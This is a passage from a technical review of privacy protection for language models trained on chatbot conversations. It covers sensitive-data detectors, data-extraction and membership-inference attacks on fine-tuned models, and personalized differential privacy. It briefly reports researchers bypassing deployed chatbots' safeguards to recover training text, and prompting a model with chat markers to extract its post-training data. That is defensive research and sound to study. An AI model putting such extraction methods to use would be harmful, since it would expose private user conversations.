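Even the broadest rule has no category for adjectives. It hides "divorced" in "Did you hear Alice is getting divorced?" only because spaCy mislabels the word as a verb, an error Shi and colleagues point out. In "I'm pregnant", it would mark "I" and leave "pregnant" for the model to learn without noise.

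### Scoring each kind of personal detail

SA-ADP, the method of Etuk and Matrawy, grades personal information instead of just marking it. Llama 3 lists the personal details in each record, and each type of detail, such as a name or phone number, gets the score

$$S=0.4\left(1-\frac{f}{N}\right)+0.3\,L+0.3\,P .$$

Here *f* is the number of details of that type and *N* is the number of all details found, so the first term is larger for rarer types. *L* is 1 if a language model classifies the type as linkable with other information about a person, and *P* is 1 if the model classifies it as protected by privacy law. Each is otherwise 0. A linkable, protected type that makes up 5% of the details scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.98.

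Scores from 0.51 to 1 get the higher noise level and scores from 0.01 to 0.50 the lower one. Although rarity has the largest weight, it almost never affects which level applies:

- A type that is both linkable and protected scores at least 0.6, so it always gets the higher level.
- A type that is neither scores at most 0.4, so it never does.
- A type that is only one of the two gets the higher level unless it makes up nearly half of all details found.

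The last case also has a gap. A linkable but unprotected type that makes up 49% of the details scores 0.504, which falls between the two ranges, so the draft, taken literally, adds no noise to it. The draft's pseudocode also divides by the number of words in the dataset instead of the number of details, which would make nearly every type look rare.

In practice, the two yes-or-no answers therefore determine almost everything, and the legal answer depends on which law applies. *What should AI forget?* (2026) notes that European law has special categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation, while California's list adds precise location, account credentials and private communications. European law also covers ordinary personal data, though less strictly. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) applied both European definitions to the facts ChatGPT had saved about its users and found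 personal data for 91% of participants and special-category data for 54%. Under the broader definition of personal data, almost every type that SA-ADP scores would count as protected.

The surgery question might never get a score. It contains no name, number or address, so the detector could easily return an empty list. If the detector did list "surgery" as health information, the formula would probably give it a high score. But the formula gives all information of the same type the same score, so a famous footballer's knee operation would score the same as an abortion.

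### How much a detector misses

Etuk and Matrawy report no error rate for their detector. Yu, Singh and colleagues had people and GPT-4o check 1% of the sentences in each pass through the data, including some with no marks, but don't report how many mistakes were found. They say their method works less well when the detector fails.

Shi and colleagues measured how often the rule that marks all 18 types of named entity missed sensitive tokens. They checked ten samples of 0.01% of the training data and calculated 95% confidence intervals.

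| Data | Missed tokens as a share of all tokens | Share of sensitive tokens missed |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.4–0.7% | 2–4% |
| ABCD (customer-service dialogues) | 0.1–1.2% | 3–37% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.3–1.2% | 3–13% |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 0.3–1.2% | 4–14% |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 0.1–0.6% | 1–4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0–1.8% | 0–60% |

In a million tokens of customer-service dialogue, the rule would miss between 1,000 and 12,000 sensitive ones. The range is wide because the samples were tiny, with each ABCD sample containing about one dialogue. The last column is also approximate, because the researchers divided the misses by the share of tokens the rule had marked, not the true share of sensitive tokens. They probably looked mainly for missed names, dates and similar details. If so, they wouldn't have counted "surgery" as a miss,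 and the true rates for private conversations would be higher.

When Shi and colleagues added light noise to the first phase to protect missed secrets, the final perplexity was 25.2 on WikiText-2 and 5.8 on ABCD, compared with 27.1 and 8.3 for DP-SGD. They then added more noise, on the assumption that the rule had missed every sensitive token. Perplexity was still lower than with DP-SGD, at 26.6 and 6.6, but accuracy was slightly lower on three of the four classification tasks.

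That second result looks too optimistic. A detector that catches nothing leaves the original text in the first phase, so hiding the private words should take about as much noise as DP-SGD uses. The calculation gives a much lower noise level only because it wrongly treats misses as random. Shi and colleagues warn that a detector that misses a secret once will probably miss it every time it appears, and they recommend removing duplicates first.

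The harm from missing a sensitive conversation depends on the training method. With personalized budgets of ε = 1 for sensitive conversations and ε = 8 for the rest, a missed conversation gets ε = 8, which lets an attacker become nearly certain that it was in the training set. If the developer drops the sensitive conversations and trains on the others without DP, a missed conversation has no protection.

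### A language model as judge

A language model can recognise that a question about surgery concerns someone's health, which the named-entity rules can't do. But published evaluations of language models used for this task mostly measure the less important kind of error.

Mireshghallah and colleagues checked 20 conversations for each topic GPT-4 had assigned and found that 87% of the labels were right on average. They had already dropped one topic, quoted emails and messages, because its accuracy was below 70%. California's privacy law lists the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive, so a developer might well need this category. Zaman and Hoque had two people check 200 of Llama's labels, spread across their health categories, and 188 were right. Llama also couldn't handle Hausa, a language spoken in Nigeria, so people who wrote in it would have been more likely to go unlabelled.

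Both checks measure how often a conversation labelled sensitive really was sensitive, but not how many sensitive conversations the model missed. A missed conversation compromises somebody's privacy, whereas a wrong "sensitive" label only makes the developer's trained model somewhat less accurate. Estimating how many were missed would require reading many conversations that had been labelled harmless. If reviewers read 300 and found nothing sensitive, up to 1% of the rest could still be sensitive (at 95% confidence), or 10,000 in a million conversations.

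Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or Llama 3.3. However, a model that checks one message at a time can classify every message correctly and still miss what they reveal together. Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 remove every message in which users described their age, sex, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had the same model guess traits of the users from the remaining messages, each of which it had classified as safe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for always guessing the most common answer. Country was sometimes easy to guess, since most people in this group who write in Portuguese live in Brazil. The model also relied on stereotypes, and it misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects.

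### When the same words are private in one place and public in another

Brown and colleagues argue that inspecting a text is not enough to tell whether it is private. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which privacy means that information stays within the setting where people expected it to stay. These expectations depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which they share it. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. If a journalist at a press conference and a friend in a private message both ask a footballer the same question about his upcoming surgery, a detector given only the text of the question has to label both the same way.

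Secrets also spread beyond the person they concern. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, Bob asks her about custody of the kids, and later Bob tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves the secret in Bob's messages to her and to Charlie. A secret can also be widely shared without being public. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for about a year before publishing anything.

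Labels can also go out of date. The journalists' findings became public, but their sources' names had to stay secret. A chat that a developer keeps for five years may mention a pregnancy that everyone now knows about, or a political opinion that has since become dangerous to hold. Correcting a label after training doesn't change what the model learned.

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2022 that language models were poor at understanding context. Today's models are far better at it, but they still have no access to context that isn't in the text, such as who was supposed to see a message. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train shared models only on text that people meant for the public, and adapt them to private text only on a user's own device.

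A less drastic option is to label by source and give every chatbot conversation the strict budget, regardless of topic. The developer knows which records came from its own chat logs, so it doesn't have to detect sensitive content such as a diagnosis. The drawback is that conversations about recipes and homework get the strict budget too. The rule also fails for conversations that reach the training set by another route. The WildChat conversations are public, and King and colleagues report that OpenAI for a time let search engines index chats that users had shared. A web crawler could collect such conversations and label them as public text.

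## What has been extracted from models trained on conversations

A strict privacy budget for every chatbot conversation lowers accuracy, so it matters how much text can be extracted from models trained on conversations. Most research on memorization has used web pages and books, which often exist in many copies. A private conversation usually has no copies, which should make it harder to extract. But developers often use conversations for fine-tuning, which may repeat each one many times.

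### How researchers measure memorization

The VaultGemma tests gave a model the start of a passage and checked whether it produced the rest. A single attempt misses text that a model produces only now and then. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, describe a measure that allows for repeated attempts. If a model has probability *r* of producing a text in one attempt, an attacker who wants to see it at least once with probability *p* needs *n* attempts, where

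$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-r)} .$$

At *r* = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 693 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. The attacker then has to work out which of the 693 outputs, if any, is real. Membership inference can help by ranking the outputs according to how likely each is to have been in the training data.

Luo and colleagues summarize earlier work showing that larger models memorize more and that repeated text is easier to extract. In their own tests, diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps, revealed fewer personal details than models that generate text from left to right.

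Rarity can raise or lower a record's privacy risk. An unusual record tends to have large gradients and so has a larger privacy loss under individual accounting, but a model is less likely to store something it has seen only once.

### From web text to post-training data

In the early studies that Luo and colleagues review, researchers extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2. Others later bypassed the safeguards of deployed chatbots and recovered training text, including long stretches of copyrighted books. This work mainly concerned pretraining text.

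Chat training makes memorized text harder to extract, but the text may still be in the model. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that the chat versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, leaked much less training data than the base versions, while further fine-tuning had no consistent effect. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Meditron, a medical model, before and after fine-tuning. When given 50 tokens from a clinical guideline, it reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of the guideline 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 7.9% afterwards.

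Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, uses conversations and worked examples. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied how much of this data can be extracted from a model. They used OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data. Post-training introduces special markers that show where a user's turn begins. When the researchers prompted the model with only the opening markers, it generated texts much like its post-training examples.

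Researchers generated a million texts with a language model and compared them with the 939,000 examples in its fine-tuning set. They looked for matches in meaning using an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts mean similar things. They estimated that comparing the texts character by character would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they recovered. In one case, the model reproduced a maths question exactly but changed some of the wrong answer options. The two versions scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning but only 0.70 for similarity of characters, below the usual cut-off of 0.9.

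Either measure can mislead when the text is private. A phone number with two wrong digits is useless to an attacker, even if the surrounding sentence makes the match nearly perfect. A reworded diagnosis does as much harm as the original, but comparing characters would miss it. It is also unclear how many of the matches came from memorization. A model that had only learned what exam questions usually look like might write some that closely resemble real ones, and the main results include no comparison with similar questions the model never saw.

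The recovered texts were still useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of them, and it did about as well on most tests as one trained on the original data, though it scored 50% instead of 66% on following instructions. Licensed training data could therefore lose much of its commercial value without anyone copying it word for word.

Barbero and colleagues note that their method doesn't work directly on closed models, because users normally can't control the markers. None of the studies discussed here measures how often a deployed chatbot reveals its users' real conversations. Outsiders would struggle to measure this, because they would need the developer's chat logs to tell a memorized conversation from an invented one.

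### Bookings recovered from a task bot

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies bots that help people with tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. At each turn, the bot writes a structured summary of what the user wants, called the dialogue state. It might record a request for an expensive restaurant and a train from Cambridge to London for two people. If a bot memorizes these summaries, an attacker could learn someone's travel plans without seeing the conversation.

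The researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 dialogues that crowd workers wrote while playing tourists and clerks. They used LoRA to make the model less likely to memorize. The attacker could see the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, but not its parameters.

In the untargeted setting, the attacker knew nothing about any dialogue and had the bot generate states. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 attempts produced 336 distinct states that matched the training data, or 14% of the distinct states generated. Most contained only one or two details, such as a train on Friday for two people.

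The attacker then ranked the outputs by how likely they were to come from the training data and kept the top 100. The table shows the percentage of these that were correct. A value is a single detail, such as a restaurant's name.

| Outputs, from ordinary sampling | Whole states | Single values |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct outputs | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Top 100 by perplexity | 26.0 | 60.5 |
| Top 100 by the new ranking | 42.0 | 70.3 |

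The new ranking gives less weight to stock phrases that the bot would be likely to produce in any context. Combining this ranking with another sampling method raised the figure for single values to 76%.

In the targeted setting, the attacker already had part of a state from the training data and asked the bot to complete it. This recovered thousands of states. The completions were then ranked, and in the best case, over 70% of the states and all of the values in the top 100 were correct.

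These percentages overstate the danger to any one person. A state counted as extracted if it matched a training state or part of one, and a value counted if it occurred anywhere in the training set. "Friday" and "two people" would meet both criteria in almost any set of bookings. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the attack on a bot trained on different dialogues, which would have shown how many correct answers were just plausible guesses.

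One of their own findings suggests that many were. As the attacker supplied more of a state, the bot's first choice for the next kind of detail went from being right 40% of the time to 70%. Its first choice for the detail itself was right only 20% to 30% of the time, however much the attacker supplied. The bot seems to have learned more about what people usually specify when they book a hotel than about what a particular person specified.

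Up to about six details, giving the attacker a longer prefix of the dialogue state made the completions less accurate, whereas earlier research on other text had found that more context helps. Repetition probably explains much of this, because MultiWOZ training carries earlier details forward. In a ten-turn dialogue, a price range mentioned in the first turn appears in all ten training examples, while a detail from the last turn appears in only one.

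Zhang and colleagues proposed two defences but didn't test them. A developer could train on whole dialogues and record only what is new in each turn, which would avoid the repetition but require more memory and data. Or the developer could encourage the bot to copy details from the current conversation, instead of generating them from what it has learned, by randomly changing the details in both the dialogue and its summary during training.

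### Contact details from medical and legal chats

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran the same attack before and after fine-tuning, a comparison missing from the task-bot study. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned each to an invented person with a name, a date of birth and contact details. A language model then extended each question into a longer chat in which the person asked for help with tasks such as writing an email to a doctor.

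The attacker knew the person's name and tried to find their city, email address and date of birth. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right answer was among 50 guesses, for Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on the medical chats.

| What else the attacker knew | City: before | After | Email: before | After | Date of birth: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
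| A few keywords about the problem | 12.2 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 21.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The chat without personal details | 8.0 | 22.6 | 9.0 | 20.8 | 0 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning taught the model some personal details, but the attack was far from reliable. Even with the rest of the chat and 50 guesses, the attacker missed about four in five email addresses. With only a name and five guesses, the attacker found 4.6% of the addresses, compared with 2.5% before fine-tuning. Some addresses could be guessed from the name alone.

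An attacker who knew nothing about the person's problem could raise the success rate for extracting cities from 7.6% to 22.3% by using generic medical text in the format of the training chats. Using the person's own chat gave almost the same rate. Resemblance to the training data seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the person's problem.

Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's problem and five guesses, fine-tuning slightly lowered the success rate for email addresses in a model with three billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 percentage points in the seven-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 points in one twice as large. Today's leading chatbots are probably much larger than any of these, so the risk could be greater for them. But developers usually fine-tune on much more data, so one person's chats make up a smaller share.

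Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash through its public interface. Knowing only a name, they raised the success rate for extracting email addresses from 5.5% to 13.2% with 50 guesses. A company that fine-tunes a closed model on its customers' chats can therefore create a leak, but the experiment did not test whether the chats that Google itself trains on can be extracted.

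Removing personal details before training caused problems of its own. The program used to remove them missed nearly half the mentions of locations and mistook some medication doses for dates of birth. The model trained on its output also learned to write placeholders. When a task required personal details from the chat, that model gave a reply without placeholders in only 64% of medical cases and 85% of legal ones, whereas the model trained on the full chats always did.

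### Whether the user's own words are safer

Furukawa and Oprea put the personal details into the assistant's replies, because fine-tuning usually trains a model to write only the replies. Details that appear only in the user's messages affect the model less directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't extract the messages that users send to a task bot, since the bot never learns to write them.

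Barbero and colleagues' results make this less reassuring. They tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This method doesn't directly train the model to write the questions, yet the model reproduced at least one word for word. For some training questions, the probability that the model would write them rose from about one in 100 billion before reinforcement learning to one in 100,000 afterwards.

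Many chatbot replies also repeat what the user wrote. If the woman asks for help with an email to her employer, the draft will probably contain her name and her diagnosis. A developer who discarded her messages and trained only on the replies would still be training on those private details.

### Real hospital records

Li and colleagues also worked with real private data, though theirs was hospital notes rather than conversations. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. Then they gave it the beginning of each record and let it continue.

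When prompted with 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model wrote a continuation that matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 28% of cases. The model before fine-tuning did so in 7% of cases, presumably because hospital notes contain a lot of standard wording. With 50-token prompts, the rates were 2.3% after fine-tuning and zero before.

Across the 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers checked each item against the original record. There is no count for the model before fine-tuning, so it's hard to say how many items were guesses. A description of an illness can make a particular age likely. Some of the names may also have been doctors' names, as in the example Li and colleagues give, and a doctor's name can recur in hundreds of records.

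They then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals and found another 128 sensitive items. The detection program had missed 30 items of protected information, mostly patients' sex. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition of protected information. They included 19 mentions of alcohol, drug or tobacco use and two of family trauma, one of which described a patient's despair after a father's death. Removing names and dates would have left such passages in the training data.

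Stopping training early wouldn't have solved the problem. In a closely related medical model, memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. In Das and colleagues' experiments with customer-service chats, by contrast, training beyond the fifth pass mostly added memorization. A developer can't assume that the most accurate version of a model has memorized little.

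### Whether models leak what is sensitive

The policies in the earlier sections give more protection to sensitive text, but models don't necessarily leak sensitive text more than other text. Furukawa and Oprea recovered many more cities and email addresses than dates of birth, which are harder to guess and arguably more useful for identity theft. Zhang and colleagues mostly recovered the sort of request that many travellers make.

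But harmless details can become sensitive in combination. A restaurant's name reveals little on its own, but a stalker who also has a date, a time and a train ticket can work out where somebody will be. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the privacy sensitivity of the extracted states from 0 to 5, and its ratings agreed well with people's. The older extraction methods tended to find details that were more sensitive on their own, but the new method's details added at least as much to the sensitivity of what the attacker already knew.

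None of these studies compares sensitive and harmless facts that occur equally often and are equally hard to guess, so they can't show whether sensitivity itself affects memorization. The evidence that repetition and model size affect it is much stronger, and there is no obvious reason a model would memorize a diagnosis better than an equally unusual recipe.

Repetition could still put some private facts at greater risk. If the woman mentions her illness once, a model will probably not store it. If she discusses it every week and has the chatbot draft emails with her name at the bottom, her name and illness may appear together in dozens of training records. Only a privacy budget for each user would cover all those records together.

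### Membership inference on larger models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) on language models at a much larger scale than before. They pretrained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, on C4, a collection of web pages. Each attack used 128 comparison models.

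After one pass through the usual amount of training data for a model's size, the attack's AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model, where guessing gives 0.5. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The researchers hadn't expected the results to vary so much with size.

Repeating the data raised the AUC even though the amount of training stayed the same. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass through the full training set and 0.74 after two passes through half of it. Fine-tuning on conversations often takes several passes, so these pretraining results probably understate its risk.

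Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a record and how easily the attacker could tell that it was in the training set. This seems to conflict with the idea that where membership inference fails, more revealing attacks fail too. Duplicates may explain part of the conflict. If a passage occurs on a hundred websites, a model can reproduce it whether or not one particular copy was in the training set, so membership inference fails on that copy. A developer who tested only membership inference could miss a secret that occurs in many conversations.

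### How much DP lowers the risk

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, tested both kinds of attack on GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with DP, using several privacy budgets and four fine-tuning methods. For the extraction test, they planted about 92 copies of a sentence containing a secret code in WikiText-2. The copies made up 0.25% of the training samples.

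Without DP, models trained with either full fine-tuning or LoRA memorized the code completely. Das and colleagues had found that LoRA protected sensitive words about as well as a very weak form of DP-SGD, but here it did not protect a secret with this many copies. Prefix-tuning and P-tuning, which train a small set of artificial prompt vectors instead of the model's own weights, led to much less memorization.

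With DP, memorization dropped sharply for full fine-tuning and LoRA, even at ε = 50. The formal guarantee is too weak to explain this, because at ε = 50 an attacker's odds could grow by a factor of *e*⁵⁰ for a single sample, and the combined budget for 92 copies would be 4,600. Clipping and a small amount of noise seem to be enough to stop GPT-2 from learning the code.

To test membership inference, the researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 news articles and used an attack that needs only one comparison model. On the larger GPT-2 without DP, the attack's AUC was 0.978 for full fine-tuning and above 0.8 for LoRA. With DP, the AUC fell to about 0.58 for all four methods. Tightening the privacy budget further barely changed the AUC, even though the formal limits at ε = 1 and ε = 10 are very different.

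Personalized budgets are meant to give a record with ε = 1 noticeably better protection than one with ε = 8. Boenisch and colleagues found a small difference between budgets using LiRA on photos. An attack that can't distinguish the budgets may be too weak, and a better one might succeed against the looser budget and fail against the stricter one. But the results also suggest that, at least against these attacks, most of the practical benefit comes from using DP at all rather than from the choice of budget.

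Differential privacy reduced accuracy for every method, and prefix-tuning lost so much that Du and colleagues advise against combining it with differential privacy. Full fine-tuning gave the best balance between accuracy and protection. The study didn't use any conversations, and both models are tiny by current standards.

### The same ε can leak very different amounts

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, found that some models revealed far more than others with the same privacy budget. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and Llama 2 on TOFU, a set of profiles of fictional authors. For each budget from ε = 1 to ε = 16, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep ε and δ the same. They kept only the models that had learned nearly as much as the best one.

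Researchers tested the emails by measuring how easily a prompt could draw out details such as phone numbers, and the profiles by asking what genre an author wrote in. At ε = 8, some of the seven-billion-parameter Llama models gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others gave it for almost none. The differences depended on the model, the dataset, the privacy budget and the number of times a secret appeared.

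None of these models violated its privacy guarantee. The ε applied to one training sample, and the largest differences came from a dataset in which Hu and colleagues had paraphrased every profile several times. Each genre therefore appeared in many samples, whose combined privacy budget was much larger than 8.

The learning rate had the largest effect on leakage, followed by the number of steps and then the batch size. Raising any of them increased leakage while ε, the stated privacy budget, stayed the same. Developers who tune these settings for accuracy tend to raise them, so they may lose practical protection. Larger batches reduced leakage if the developer took correspondingly fewer steps, so the large batches that private training needs aren't a problem in themselves.

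Hu and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The noise in later steps may hide some of what the model learned earlier, so the finished model's true ε could be lower than the stated one, by different amounts for different settings. Or the models may share one pair of ε and δ but have different ε at other values of δ. They tested the first explanation by auditing the models with planted texts, but the audited ε barely correlated with how much the models revealed (−0.13). Either the audit was too weak to measure the true ε or the true ε doesn't predict this kind of leakage.

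A regulator who found one model safe at ε = 4 therefore couldn't assume that every model with a smaller budget is at least as safe. One company's conversations at ε = 2 might also be easier to extract than another's at ε = 4. Within a single training run, all records share the learning rate and the number of steps, so the budgets should be a better guide to which conversations are safer. But Du, Hu and their colleagues gave every record in a run the same budget, so they didn't test this.

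## Whether a budget set by content gives the content away

If a developer gives conversations about illness a budget of 0.5 and all other conversations a budget of 8, a conversation's budget reveals whether it is about illness. Most of the theory of personalized DP avoids this problem by assuming that budgets are independent of the data.

### A guarantee that holds the label still

Much of the literature defines personalized DP by swapping, which means the guarantee for record *i* compares two datasets that have the same list of budgets and differ only in the content of that record. The definition therefore compares the woman's conversation with a request for a recipe only if that request also has a budget of 0.5, and no recipe request in this developer's training set does.

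*Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) shows that an algorithm can satisfy the usual definition perfectly while ignoring the data and publishing the list of budgets, because the definition treats the budgets as fixed when a record's content changes. But when budgets are set by content, the list shows which conversations were about illness.

Their main counterexample is less obvious. Each of *n* people has a 1 or a 0, which might stand for having a disease or not. Everyone with a 1 demands complete privacy (ε = 0), and everyone with a 0 demands none (ε = ∞). The algorithm averages the numbers with weights proportional to the budgets, adds Laplace noise, and cuts the result off at −1 and 3:

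$$M(x)=\mathrm{clip}_{[-1,3]}\left(\frac{\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i}{\sum_i \varepsilon_i}+\mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sum_i \varepsilon_i}\right)\right).$$

Changing person *i*'s number moves the average by at most ε<sub>*i*</sub>/∑ε, and the noise has scale 1/∑ε, so the privacy loss is at most ε<sub>*i*</sub>, as the definition requires.

Now suppose everyone has the disease. All the budgets are 0, the noise is infinitely large, and the result is −1 or 3 with equal probability. If even one person were healthy, the budgets would add up to infinity, the noise would vanish, and the result would be exactly 0. (The paper gives 1, but the argument holds for any fixed value between −1 and 3.) An attacker who sees −1 or 3 can therefore infer from the noise that all *n* people have the disease, although all of them asked for complete privacy.

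### Why the label can't change freely either

An obvious repair is to let the content and the budget change together, and to apply the stricter of the two budgets. Cyffers and Ziani call this arbitrary personalized DP. If a record has the budget (ε, δ) in *D* and (ε′, δ′) in *D′*, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\min(\varepsilon,\varepsilon')}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\min(\delta,\delta').$$

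This would hide, at ε = 0.5, whether the woman's conversation was about illness or a recipe, but it would also require nearly the same protection for every recipe. Cyffers and Ziani credit this result to Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao, and prove it themselves because they knew of no public source that stated it formally.

Let ε\* and δ\* be the strictest values that any record may have. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, such as two recipes with a budget of 8. Let *D″* be the same dataset with a conversation at the strictest budget in that position. Both *D* and *D′* are neighbours of *D″*, so

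$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon^*}\Pr[M(D'')\in S]+\delta^*,$$

$$\Pr[M(D'')\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon^*}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta^*.$$

Substituting the second line into the first gives

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{2\varepsilon^*}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon^*})\,\delta^* .$$

The recipes therefore have an effective budget of at most 1, whatever their labels. A uniform budget of 0.5 would satisfy this definition, so the labels can at most double that budget. If any record is allowed to have ε = 0, the model can't depend on the data at all. The proof applies to every algorithm.

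Like most researchers, Cyffers and Ziani respond by fixing the budgets separately from the data. That makes sense if the developer labels by source and gives all chatbot conversations the same budget, because swapping one conversation for another then doesn't change the label. It doesn't help a developer who labels by topic.

### Removing the label along with the record

Chaudhuri and Courtade propose add-remove heterogeneous DP instead. A record is now a pair (*x*, ε) of content and budget, and neighbouring datasets differ by one whole pair. For every dataset *D*, every pair that could occur and every set *S* of outcomes, the algorithm must satisfy

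$$e^{-\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[M(D+(x,\varepsilon))\in S]}{\Pr[M(D)\in S]}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Publishing the list of budgets fails this test because adding a pair always makes the list longer. The impossibility proof also doesn't apply to this definition, because replacing a recipe with a conversation about illness now counts as a removal and an addition. Their budgets add up to 8.5, so going through *D″* no longer puts a tight limit on the recipes.

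The guarantee has an equivalent meaning in terms of an attacker's mistakes. Suppose the attacker examines the model to decide whether a certain pair was in the training data. If *a* is the rate of false alarms and *b* the rate of misses, the definition holds exactly when every possible test satisfies

$$a+e^{\varepsilon}b\ge 1\quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon}a+b\ge 1 .$$

At ε = 0.5, an attacker who allows 5% false alarms can detect the record at most 8.2% of the time.

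For the woman's conversation, the protection depends on what the attacker is trying to find out:

| What the attacker wants to know | Bound on ε | Largest change in the odds | Ceiling from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this medical conversation in the training set? | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| Was this harmless conversation in the training set? | 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| Was this user's conversation the medical one or the harmless one? | 8.5 | 4,915 | 99.98% |

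With a uniform budget of 0.5, the bound in the last row would be 1 and the ceiling would be 73%. Separate budgets protect the medical conversation as well as the uniform budget does against the attacker in the first row, but much less well against the attacker in the last row.

This can happen even if the medical conversation leaves no trace in the model. An attacker who knows that the woman contributed one conversation can look for the harmless conversation, which is easier to detect, and, if it is missing, conclude that she wrote about her illness. Leaving medical conversations out of training lowers the bound only from 8.5 to 8.

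In practice, the attacker would need a good idea of what else she might have written, and there are countless possible recipes. The attacker would also need to know that she contributed something. Chaudhuri and Courtade give a formula for an attacker who knows every other record but doesn't know whether there is one more. With only these two conversations as candidates, such an attacker can't have a probability above 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−0.5</sup> + *e*<sup>−8</sup>), or 62%, of being right in each of the three cases (medical, harmless or nothing). But if a company trains on all its users' conversations by default, knowing that someone uses the chatbot may be enough to know that they contributed.

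The new definition permits the algorithm in the disease example if the two kinds of people described there are the only ones possible. Adding a sick person never changes the distribution of the algorithm's results, and adding a healthy person may change it without limit. The algorithm still exposes sick people to anyone who knows that they took part. Chaudhuri and Courtade acknowledge that their guarantee can be weak against an attacker who knows the exact size of the dataset.

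### Why the sampling mechanism passes

Jorgensen and colleagues' sampling mechanism, which randomly drops records with strict budgets before running an ordinary DP algorithm, satisfies the new definition. It decides whether to keep each record based on that record's own budget and a threshold chosen in advance. Adding a conversation about illness therefore doesn't change how the mechanism treats any other record, and the original proof still holds without any assumption about which budgets go with which topics.

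The developer must choose the threshold without looking at the data. If the developer picks the threshold that gives the smallest error for the budgets in the training set, as in the threshold baseline, those budgets influence the result.

Protecting the label doesn't remove the bias that comes from using some people's data more than others'. If an estimate of an average gives each person a weight *w* that depends on their budget, then with more and more data it approaches

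$$\text{true average}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,w)}{\mathrm{E}[w]} .$$

Chaudhuri and Courtade tested several methods on body weights and preferred privacy budgets that GPT-4o made up for about 2,200 imaginary people. Heavier people tended to want more privacy. With a threshold of 0.5, the sampling mechanism's error nearly vanished as the sample grew, while the error of the other methods, including sampling with a threshold of 2, stayed constant. In a similar test on education levels, no method's error vanished.

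### Hiding whether a record was sensitive

*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis et al., 2017) had already described exclusion attacks, in which the absence of data reveals a secret. In its example, a smart building tracks where people are, except in the smokers' lounge. If Alice asks for Bob's location and gets no answer, she knows he is in the lounge. The paper shows that if the sensitive records are dropped and the rest are protected with a budget of τ, the fact that a record was sensitive is also protected only at the level of τ.

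Their own definition limits this leak directly. If *D* contains a sensitive record and *D′* has any other record in its place, then

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The inequality doesn't have to hold in reverse when the replacement is harmless. An outcome may prove that a record was harmless, but it can't be much more likely when the record is sensitive than when it is harmless. The impossibility proof needs the inequality in both directions, so it doesn't apply.

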